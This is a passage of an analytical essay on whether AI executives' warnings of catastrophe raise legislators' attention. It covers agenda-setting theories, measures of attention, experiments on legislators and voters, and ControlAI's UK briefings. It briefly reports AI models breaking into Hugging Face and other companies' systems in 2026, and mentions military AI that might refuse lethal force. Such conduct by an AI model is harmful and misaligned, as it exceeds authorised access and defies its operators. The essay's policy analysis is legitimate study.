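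The signatories' charges vary in strength. The prospectus supports their charge that Anthropic is racing towards self-improving AI, and the leaked draft and the earlier fight over SB 1047 support the charge about lobbying. Their claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is harder to defend, because the company announced the February change in a long public post. They also did not show that Anthropic was less safe than its competitors. In the Future of Life Institute's summer index, the three companies with failing grades were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The signatories singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company.

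Anthropic told Nolan that it wanted to start a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company could also succeed commercially. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the "most likely company to get everyone killed". These researchers distrust Anthropic because they believe its product could be catastrophic, so their criticism gives legislators no reason to think the danger is imaginary.

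### People with less to gain

A biased person's claim can still be true. Even if Amodei wanted regulation only to hurt his rivals, a model could still help someone build a biological weapon. His motives affect how much weight his word should carry, but a senator who gives it none still has to look at the other evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from people who do not share the companies' interests. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to criticise it freely, as Swoboda and colleagues recount. Academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement that year along with the executives. Coxon gave up his job. Krueger defended the warnings but criticised the companies in the same testimony, saying that some people in the industry wanted money and others wanted AI to replace humanity.

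These people are not perfectly neutral. A researcher who warns of extinction may get attention and grants, and a safety charity needs donors. But they would not profit from a law that protected Anthropic from competition, so neither Sacks's argument nor the hype argument explains why they agree with Amodei about the danger.

Other independent experts think he is wrong. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and said it distracted people from more important problems. Legislators therefore cannot settle the matter by relying on independent experts instead of the executives.

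Legislators can make more progress with narrower claims. In February, Anthropic said that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though it could not argue strongly that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A company that only wanted to frighten people would probably have left out this uncertainty. Congress could pay an independent laboratory to run a larger trial and publish the results, which senators could read without having to decide whether to trust Amodei.

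## Legislative attention and how it is measured

The third premise of the argument is that warnings make legislators give frontier AI more attention than they otherwise would. A senator who doubts Amodei's motives can still give the issue attention by holding a hearing on his warning. Testing the premise requires a definition of attention, a way to count it, and an estimate of what the count would have been without the warning.

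Legislative attention is the time and effort that a legislature gives a subject. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on how AI could help Congress supervise federal agencies, points out that members divide limited time among hundreds of policy areas, campaigning and constituents. Attention to AI therefore usually comes at the expense of something else.

### Attention, agreement, agenda and law

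Legislators can pay attention to a warning without agreeing with the person who gave it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2 percent involved investing in AI or helping people adopt it, 21.8 percent involved regulation or restriction, and 2.3 percent involved compensating workers. A leader who warned about lost jobs could therefore get a parliament talking about AI and work, but most of the proposals could be for more AI. Conversely, a representative who agrees with Amodei but works only on farm subsidies adds nothing to Congress's attention to AI.

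A legislature's agenda is the short list of subjects on which it is seriously considering action. In mid-September 2026, Senator Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that none of these proposals had a timetable for a vote. The senators had given AI a good deal of attention, but their proposals were not on the agenda.

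A subject can also reach the agenda without leading to a law. The proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, for example, reached a vote in both chambers in 2025. Congress can also pass a law on a subject it has given little attention. Because it combines many small bills into the annual defence authorisation act, an AI provision can become law without a hearing or debate of its own.

The countries whose parliaments mention AI most often do not always pass the most laws on it. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, Spain's parliament led the world in mentions of AI between 2016 and 2024, with 1,200. Spain passed 11 AI-related laws in those years, while Portugal passed 20. In general, the countries in the comparison that discussed AI more also passed more laws on it, but Portugal, Belgium and Russia were exceptions.

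### How subjects reach the agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon developed one of the best-known theories of agendas in the 1980s. He drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979 with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport. As the study-guide publisher SuperSummary explains, he distinguished the governmental agenda, the subjects officials are paying serious attention to, from the decision agenda, the subjects they are close to deciding on. Here, "agenda" means the decision agenda.

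Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix, often because of new statistics or a dramatic event. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, sometimes years before any politician wants them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and changes in who holds power. A subject reaches the decision agenda when someone connects all three during a brief opportunity that Kingdon called a policy window.

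On this theory, a warning without a dramatic event is one of many claims about problems. It may encourage specialists to draft proposals, but legislators will probably not vote on them until an election or some other change creates an opportunity. If a warning coincides with a dramatic event, legislators look for a proposal they can use quickly, so it matters whether anyone has already written one. Altman had no draft bill to offer when he proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but the leaders who signed the DNA letter in 2026 could point to a bill already before the Senate.

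Kingdon also thought that a dramatic event by itself seldom puts a subject on the agenda. It is more effective when it confirms a worry people already had. A warning that seemed to achieve nothing in 2023 could therefore have made legislators react more strongly to an accident in 2026.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed another theory, punctuated equilibrium, in 1993. They argued that policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. They wrote with James True in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that most models of policymaking explained either the stability or the change, and that theirs explained both.

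*The Politics of Attention*, by Jones and Baumgartner, argues that limited attention causes governments to underreact to evidence for a long time and then overreact, a pattern it calls disproportionate information-processing. A legislature can handle hundreds of subjects only by leaving most of them to specialised committees, agencies and interest groups, which tend to share a view of their subject and keep policy stable. Party leaders can consider only a few subjects at a time. When a subject attracts their interest, newcomers describe the problem differently, other committees claim a role and journalists cover the dispute, which attracts still more people.

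Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts that most warnings will draw very little legislative attention and a few will draw far more than their content seems to justify. A dramatic event makes a burst of attention more likely, but a small event can also set off a large burst if pressure has been building. A warning can also matter without an event if it changes how people understand the subject. For example, legislators who saw AI as an industry to promote might begin to see it as a security threat, and a different committee might then take up the issue.

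Both theories allow for long delays, which makes them hard to test. If a warning in 2023 helped cause a burst of activity in 2026, a count of hearings in the month after the warning would not show it. Either theory can also explain almost any sequence of events in hindsight.

### The measures and their faults

Hearings take committee time and leave a public record, so they are an obvious measure of attention, but it is hard to decide which ones are about AI. *Hearings*, an online tracker, lists meetings that have AI in the title or the committee's name, and describes its coverage as partial. In May 2026 it listed a House hearing on "court packing" (adding judges to the Supreme Court) because the subcommittee holding it also deals with AI.

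Counts of formal hearings can also leave out relevant meetings. In April 2026, members discussed their fears about AI at a House subcommittee roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a page from Rep. Min's office, says the conversation covered government data, fake pornography and military systems that might refuse to use lethal force, and "took a turn toward the existential".

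Hearings with the same label can cover different subjects. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate Judiciary Committee's "Oversight of AI" series, which included the hearing where Amodei warned about biological weapons and one on the future of journalism. Counting senators' questions would separate these subjects better than counting hearings. *C-QUERI* (2025) provides a dataset that divides the transcripts of 16,130 congressional hearings into questions and answers, but it covers only transcripts available by April 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Congress takes between two months and two years to publish a transcript, so researchers who rely on the official record cannot yet divide up the transcripts for all of 2026 in this way.

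Bills are easier to count, but members can introduce one with little effort and no expectation of passing it. A bill introduced in both chambers may count twice, while a huge bill with ten AI provisions may count once. The dozens of AI bills Bullis found in September 2026 included some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow, so the total does not show what Congress wants to do.

Counting mentions of AI in the Congressional Record and the records of other parliaments helps cover members who introduce no bills. Stanford HAI counts a session once if anyone mentions AI in it, so a passing remark has the same weight as a day-long debate. The count can also rise simply because a parliament sits for longer. Researchers can correct for longer sittings by measuring AI's share of all speeches, as Chueri and Törnberg do. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) applies the same idea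 to a wider range of subjects in 28 European parliaments, where the economy and the running of government take up much of the debate.

AI has also made how much Congress writes a less reliable sign of effort. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker studied members' use of AI to write resolutions and other documents. If AI makes these documents quicker to produce, Congress may publish more about AI even if members and their staff spend no more time on the subject.

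Press releases are available much sooner than transcripts. Capitol Releases counts how many press releases from all 100 senators contain a given term each week. The series begins in January 2025, too late to measure the response to Altman's first testimony. Press releases also reflect what senators want voters to notice, which may differ from what they work on.

Writing to a company can take more effort than signing a general statement of concern, as Casar's detailed questions to Anthropic did. But there is no complete public register of such letters, and a simple count would treat a detailed letter and a signed statement alike.

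Staff time comes closest to the definition of attention and is the hardest to observe. Congress publishes its payroll every quarter, including staff names, so a researcher could find out whether an office had hired an AI specialist, but the payroll does not show how many hours anyone spent on AI.

Another approach is to examine each member's public statements. *What Washington says about AGI* used Claude to research these for every member of Congress, and GPT-4o to score separately how seriously each member took AGI and how much they worried about existential risk. Scoring the two separately helps to distinguish attention from agreement, although the author warned that the scores were subjective and noisy. According to the narrated version on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, three years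 after ChatGPT's release.

### What the counts show from 2022 to 2026

Several series cover parts of the period, but none covers all of it. A dash in the table means the source gives no comparable figure.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional AI hearings (Stanford HAI) | 18 | 131 | – | 102 | – |
| AI bills proposed in Congress (Stanford HAI) | – | 171 | 221 | – | – |
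| State AI laws (Stanford HAI) | – | 49 | 131 | 150 | – |
| State AI bills introduced (MultiState) | – | – | 635 | 1,208 | – |
| AI's share of speeches in 33 parliaments (Chueri and Törnberg) | – | 1.06% | – | – | 1.70% (January–April) |

The largest jump came in 2023, when the number of witnesses at AI hearings rose sevenfold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) links the growth to the spread of generative AI from late 2022. The executives' warnings also began to attract wide notice in 2023, so annual figures cannot separate their effect from ChatGPT's. The 131 witnesses also include Altman and Amodei, whose appearances cannot be evidence that their testimony raised attention, because the Senate invited them before they testified.

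Mentions of AI in congressional committee reports also rose, from about 74 in 2021 and 2022 to 136 in 2023 and 2024. Members proposed almost three times as many AI bills in 2024 as in 2022, but only four passed in 2024.

The federal bill count is difficult to continue beyond 2024 because trackers' counts for the same year differ widely. For 2024, Stanford HAI counted 221 federal AI bills, while MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted only 107. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* counted 145, one of which had passed, in the Congress that began in January 2025, up to about February 2026. The apparent fall from Stanford HAI's 221 to Legis1's 145 could therefore be entirely due to different definitions. Anyone who searches Congress.gov, the official database of bills, also has to choose which terms to include.

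Even figures from the same organisation may not be comparable. Stanford HAI counted 27 US federal AI laws from 2016 to 2024 in its 2025 report, but 25 from 2016 to 2025 in its 2026 report. The total fell because Stanford HAI changed its method, not because Congress repealed any laws.

Counts of state AI legislation show that activity rose, but they differ on how much. States passed 15 percent more AI laws in 2025 than in 2024 by Stanford HAI's figures, and 46 percent more by MultiState's. The National Conference of State Legislatures, cited in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), counted only bills aimed at the private sector, which rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025. For 2026, Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) reported 1,561 bills in 45 states by the end of March. That is more than MultiState found in all of 2025, but the two sources may not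 count the same things.

Most state legislation on AI has little to do with catastrophic risk. Thirty states had laws on intimate deepfakes by the end of 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and 17 had laws on deepfakes in elections. The frontier safety laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act came only in late 2025 and would account for two of that year's 150 state AI laws. In spring 2026, new laws in Indiana, Utah and Washington limited health insurers' use of AI.

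The federal data are no easier to divide. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists restrictions on developers and deployers separately from consumer protections, but deployers include companies that merely use AI. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, but that law concerns intimate images published without consent. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*, a law firm's preview of the year's congressional oversight, also covers politically biased chatbots, synthetic media and risks to children. Data centres raise other issues, such as electricity costs.

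Stanford HAI divides hearing witnesses by subject. From 2017 to 2025, 113 testified on general AI governance and 74 on national security and defence, but neither category isolates frontier safety. The data are better for labour risk. Chueri and Törnberg found that the share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 percent in 2023 to 33.8 percent in early 2026. Because AI's share of all speeches also rose, speeches on AI and work grew from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the total. The researchers checked their AI classifier against 538 speeches that a person had coded, and it identified relevant speeches correctly 97.8 percent of the time. Nobody has published a comparable series for catastrophic risk.

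### Testing whether one statement raised attention

To test whether a statement affected legislative attention, a researcher can count some form of attention for equal periods before and after it, then subtract the rise expected from the existing trend. For example, if a chief executive warns of catastrophe, the researcher could count senators' press releases about frontier AI safety in the four weeks before the warning and the four weeks after.

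| Week (invented data) | Releases | Expected from the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4 before | 10 | – |
| 3 before | 12 | – |
| 2 before | 14 | – |
| 1 before | 16 | – |
| 1 after | 19 | 18 |
| 2 after | 21 | 20 |
| 3 after | 33 | 22 |
| 4 after | 35 | 24 |

Senators' attention, measured by the number of releases they published, seems to have doubled after the warning, from 52 releases to 108. Releases were already rising by two a week, and if that had continued, there would have been 84 in the second period. The other 24 could be due to the warning or to something else.

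The researcher then repeats the calculation for, say, 20 dates on which no AI leader said anything notable. If six of those dates also show an excess of 24 or more, a jump of this size is common and is weak evidence that the warning mattered. If none does, the jump is unusual, and the researcher can look for its cause.

Judging whether the warning caused the increase requires a list of other events in the same weeks. Suppose an AI system hacked a hospital at the start of the third week after the warning. Then 22 of the 24 extra releases came after the hack. The hack would explain the increase better than the warning, although the warning may have made senators more ready to respond, as Kingdon's theory suggests.

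Four weeks is a short time from which to estimate a trend. A congressional recess can also reduce the number of press releases about AI, so it helps to measure AI's share of all press releases instead. Researchers should choose the length of the periods before seeing the data, because they can often find one that gives the result they want. Attention may also cause the warning, if executives choose to speak when interest is already growing.

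A monthly count cannot separate the effects of two events three days apart. Suppose a leader gives a warning on the 7th, a hack follows on the 10th, and the month has 40 more releases than the trend predicts. Either the warning or the hack might have caused all 40, or each might have caused 20. The monthly total would be the same in each case. Data from earlier months would improve the estimate of the trend but would not show which event caused the increase.

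Daily counts help a little, because only the warning could have caused a rise on the 8th or 9th. But Senate offices may take a week to write a letter and much longer to draft a bill, so a slow response to the warning would be mixed with the response to the hack.

A monthly count cannot separate events that happen close together, as several did in July 2026. Hassabis published his plan on the 14th, and Hugging Face disclosed on the 16th that someone had broken into its systems. On the 21st, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes that Warner introduced a bill that day to test frontier models before release. *Pacing the Frontier* followed a week later. Even a daily count could wrongly present Warner's bill as a response to OpenAI's admission, although his staff must have started drafting it earlier.

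Researchers can learn more about why legislators take an interest in AI by checking which events they cite in their writing. Hawley, for example, used Amodei's unemployment range in a recognisable way without naming him. But legislators may cite whichever event will best persuade their colleagues, and they may have several reasons for their interest. In September 2026, IAPP linked Congress's interest in AI safety to recent cyber incidents, but also relayed an account that a researcher's resignation had largely motivated the Senate's bipartisan bill.

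## Experiments on what moves legislators and voters

When a warning and an accident come three days apart, the dates alone don't show which of them influenced Congress. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators receive a message, what it contains or who delivers it. If the groups are large enough and then behave differently, the message is the likely reason. Researchers have run such experiments on state legislators and the public, though mostly with messages quite unlike Amodei's or Altman's.

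### Stories and expert information

In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States, an experiment they reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023). Some offices received a story about AI, others received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. The researchers' summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, mentions a story about growing competition with China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

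An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in economics. Offices responded more in states with more professional legislatures and those with less experience of AI policy.

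These percentages are relative. If 5 in every 100 control offices had engaged, a 34 percent increase would bring the number to just under 7. A click also takes very little attention, and an aide may have done the clicking. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT, and Robert Williams's arrest was a harm that had already happened to a real person. The experiment is a good reason to put a story in a letter to a legislator, but a story about a future catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, might not work as well because there is no actual victim to describe.

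Senninger and Seeberg, in *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, compared how strongly public concern, attention from rival parties, news stories and statistics draw politicians to a problem. Statistics and public opinion drew the most interest, according to *Why Politicians Click*, a summary of their field experiment. This favours warnings about jobs, since legislators can follow the unemployment rate. The nearest thing to a statistic for catastrophic risk is a set of expert guesses that range from almost zero to over 90 percent. An executive's interview reaches most politicians as a news story, so it may interest them less than a poll showing that their voters are worried.

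### The same briefing from two messengers

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) directly tested the effect of the messenger in *The Limits of Lobbying*. They ran four field experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, working with three lobbyists on real bills and budget items.

In the first experiment, a citizen advocate and a staff member of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave legislators the same information about bills to help veterans. The advocate, a disabled veteran who knew many of the legislators, met 22 of the 24 assigned to him. The staff member met 25 of his 29. Each legislator heard about four bills drawn at random from a list of 16, and the researchers then checked which bills the legislators cosponsored.

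In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information about education funding and asked them to tweet their support.

| Messenger | Subject | Measure of support | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate, 2016 | Veterans | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Legislative staff member, 2016 | Veterans | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| College's lobbyist, 2016 | Education | Tweets | 2.9% | 1.4% |
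| College's lobbyist, 2017 | Education | Tweets | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Trade association president, 2018 | Education | Tweets | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect, but the staff member seemed to raise support by about 4 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for the popularity of the bills. The unadjusted estimate of more than 10 points was too high because he had by chance drawn more popular bills. Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates.

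This is the most relevant experiment on whom legislators trust, but it compares only one advocate with one staff member. Legislators may have found the staff member more likeable or better prepared. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he had personally briefed about 75 legislators in a Southern state on behalf of a caucus, so the persuasive staff member may have been one of the researchers. The results on tweets are weaker still. In the 2016 education experiment, the difference was only six supportive tweets versus three.

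An AI executive is more like the trade association president than the staff member, because the executive and the president both speak for organisations that would gain or lose from the law. If legislators discount information from such people, they would give more weight to facts about what a model can do in biology when NIST or a committee's own staff supplied them.

But Camp and colleagues measured whether legislators would publicly support measures already under consideration. A warning could still make a legislator study a subject for the first time, which is what the third premise requires. The education experiments also left out people who decide what gets a vote: some or all of the party leaders and, in the 2018 experiment, the heads of important committees.

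Two earlier experiments that Camp and colleagues discuss had mixed results. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbyists could change a legislator's position by talking to a member of staff over dinner, but not in the capitol building. The dinners raised legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 percentage points. The conversations in both places were private, so the setting seems to matter even when no outsider is listening.

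In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that about 60 percent of campaigns did not change policy. Congress's failure to pass what Altman asked for in 2023 is therefore only weak evidence that senators didn't believe him.

### The British briefings

ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff have spent two years taking the executives' 2023 statement on extinction to legislators, most of whom had apparently never heard of it.

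*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes 140 introductory briefings in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026. She met parliamentarians in 126 of them and only their staff in the other 14. About 42 percent of the sample came from the House of Commons, 35 percent from the House of Lords, and 22 percent from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

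She does not count how many lawmakers had heard the risk explained before. In her earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimated that 80 to 85 percent of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. A staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that ControlAI has met lawmakers more than 300 times in several countries. Most of the time, these lawmakers had never had extinction risk explained to them and did not know of the 2023 statement.

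If this is accurate, the argument's first premise, that warnings reach legislators, was false for most of these people. The statement was probably the best-known warning about AI that Altman, Amodei or Hassabis had signed. However, Miotti and colleagues were asking donors for $50 million a year to raise awareness, so they had reason to stress how little legislators knew. Some legislators may also have read about the statement in 2023 and forgotten it.

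The executives' names still helped ControlAI get parliamentarians' attention. When García Martínez herself told a parliamentarian that AI could cause extinction, she had to prove it, and she did not think a campaigner had the authority to do so. She therefore showed them the list of signatories and let them find Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Bill Gates on it. Some suspected the chief executives of exaggerating to attract investment. She needed people with less to gain to overcome these doubts, so she pointed to Hinton and another prominent AI scientist, Yoshua Bengio, and to employees who had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak freely.

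At the end of each briefing, ControlAI asks the parliamentarian to support a short statement. Staff and members who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of those briefed had signed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a later assessment by lgonza and a co-author, counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. It puts the share of parliamentarians who signed after meeting ControlAI at 48.5 percent. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then, so roughly 80 people signed after one. The others signed by email or before their meeting. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among its supporters.

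The signatories' beliefs are less clear. In the statement's only sentence about extinction, they note that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives "have stated" that reducing the risk should be a global priority. A parliamentarian can accept that these people said so without agreeing with them. In the rest of the statement, the signatories call superintelligence a threat to national and global security and ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and someone worried mainly about cyberattacks could sign all of it.

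ControlAI is reporting on its own work and had no comparison group. The parliamentarians who accepted a meeting were probably more interested in AI than those who ignored the invitation. García Martínez says that recruiting became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, because members introduced colleagues and felt safer joining a group. Some later signatories may therefore have been influenced more by a colleague than by the briefing. She also acknowledges other causes, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

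ControlAI could have tested its briefings with little extra effort. It could not meet all 650 members of the Commons at once, so it could have chosen half at random to invite first, then compared how often the two halves mentioned AI in debates. It could also have left the chief executives off the list of names in half of the meetings to measure how much including them helped.

The lgonza assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, which shows whether its pace was unusual but not whether its briefings caused the signatures. The writers, who disclose that they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, place the campaign at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, recruited 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, while ControlAI recruited 125 in 16 months, or 94 a year. But only 93 of the 125 sat at Westminster,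 which is about 70 a year. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 members of the Commons in about 12 months. It had wealthy, well-connected leaders and a popular cause, whereas ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament.

The figures also suggest that meetings recruit supporters far more efficiently than mass emails. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent politicians over 10,000 emails, and lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to those emails. The emails may also have made members more willing to accept a meeting. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) counts more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers across Britain and the United States.

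In Britain the AI companies and their allies mostly lobby ministers, whom ControlAI has hardly met. The lgonza assessment counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Members of Parliament don't have to disclose their meetings, so nobody can compare what the companies told them.

The briefings led to some parliamentary activity. ControlAI credits its campaign with two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 the Labour member Alex Sobel, who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment that would let the government order an AI system or data centre to shut down in an emergency. Eleven members from three parties cosponsored it. Sobel also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. He introduced it as an individual member, and such bills very rarely become law,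 according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In Canada, one ControlAI employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months. Miotti and colleagues say these briefings led to several parliamentary hearings, where Krueger was one of the witnesses.

Some politicians now use the executives' warnings against the companies. Berger, a London politician, took the warnings seriously and trusted the companies less because of them. In a July interview with Fortune (2026), Berger complained that the companies were racing towards superintelligence "despite acknowledging that it could pose an existential threat to humanity".

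García Martínez noticed little difference between British parties in how the meetings went. American legislators may be harder to approach this way, because AI has become a more partisan issue in the United States. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how this happened in state legislatures, where early work on AI had appeared bipartisan.

### From the news to voters

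Publicity can get people talking about a subject. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* describes an experiment in which 48 mostly small American news outlets published articles on agreed subjects in weeks that the researchers chose at random. Over a week, the articles produced 13,166 additional Twitter posts about the broad policy areas they covered, equal to about 63 percent of a normal day's discussion. An interview with Amodei that dozens of large outlets repeat can presumably prompt more discussion.

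Legislators may respond more to economic arguments about AI than to others. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied how Americans and their policymakers discussed the economic, geopolitical and ethical sides of AI, and found that public discussion influenced policymakers only when it concerned the economy. The study was not an experiment and predates the events of 2026, but its finding is consistent with how easily Amodei's forecast about jobs spread through the Senate.

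Some critics of the extinction warnings fear that they distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ.

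The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was small and was not statistically reliable when Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale and corrected for the number of tests they ran.

The evidence on distraction is more mixed than the paper's title implies. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of ten. After correction, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop. The experiments show no consistent sign of distraction, but they can't rule out a small effect.

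Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. So a politician who follows voters' views would have reason to deal with misinformation or job losses first, even after a successful campaign to warn voters about extinction.

People can also worry about two dangers at once more easily than a committee can find time for hearings on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutions, funding and regulators' attention. The experiments therefore don't answer a critic who thinks that Amodei's testimony on biological weapons used up time the Senate could have spent on biased software.

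### A Harvard audience

A long conversation might persuade people more than five headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

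The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to impede them. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose by only one range, from 50 to 70 percent. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

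Newcomers changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. This is encouraging for people who brief legislators, since most of the legislators García Martínez met were also newcomers. It may also mean that people are easier to persuade before they have heard the best objections.

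These results are weak evidence of how the public or Congress would react. The audience was unrepresentative, since they had chosen to attend an evening talk by Soares on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 percent of them already agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. The study had no control group. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk did not convince them. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, so some participants may have felt pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. The researchers did not survey the audience again a month later, so the results don't show whether any change in views lasted.

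### How to test an executive's warning

None of these studies compared an AI executive with an academic, an official or a former employee as the source of the same warning, or compared an executive's public warning with the same warning given in private. Battaglini and Makarov's laboratory games varied the audience, but the messages were abstract, unlike a chief executive's warning to a senator.

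A fairly simple experiment could test whether the source of a warning affects how legislators respond. A researcher could send state legislators the same page about AI and biological weapons under the name of Amodei, a university biologist, a NIST official or a former Anthropic employee, with the permission of all four. The researcher could record which offices asked for a briefing and which legislators later cosponsored a relevant bill.

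Public and private warnings are much harder to compare, because once a warning is public, the legislators who were supposed to hear it only in private can read it too. The researcher could avoid this by giving a random half of the offices a confidential briefing and measuring their response for a month before the executive publishes the same text. This would show what the private warning achieved alone and whether publication added anything for offices that had already heard it. To separate the effect of publication from other events, the executive could let the researcher choose the publication date at random, as the 48 news outlets did. Few executives would agree to delay an urgent warning for an experiment.

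Congress may also be too small for such a test. Suppose that 16 percent of legislators would cosponsor a bill anyway and that a warning raises this to 20 percent, roughly the effect of the staff member in the veterans experiment. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researcher needs about this many legislators in each group:

7.84 × (0.16 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,440

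Congress has 535 voting members, just enough for the two groups of about 256 needed to detect a rise of 10 points, if every member took part. Asking each member about several bills would help, as it did in the veterans experiment, but an experiment on Congress could easily miss a small effect of a single warning. The state legislatures have more than 7,300 members, enough for five groups of 1,440.

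## September 2026: a test of cause and effect

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called in an essay for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him the same day. Less than three months later, members of Congress had written the strictest frontier AI bills so far. This timing doesn't show that the essay led to the bills, because any of three other things could have moved legislators without it: AI agents had broken into other companies' computers over the summer, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic in protest the same week as the essay, and the midterm elections were then seven weeks away.

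### The break-ins and the first responses

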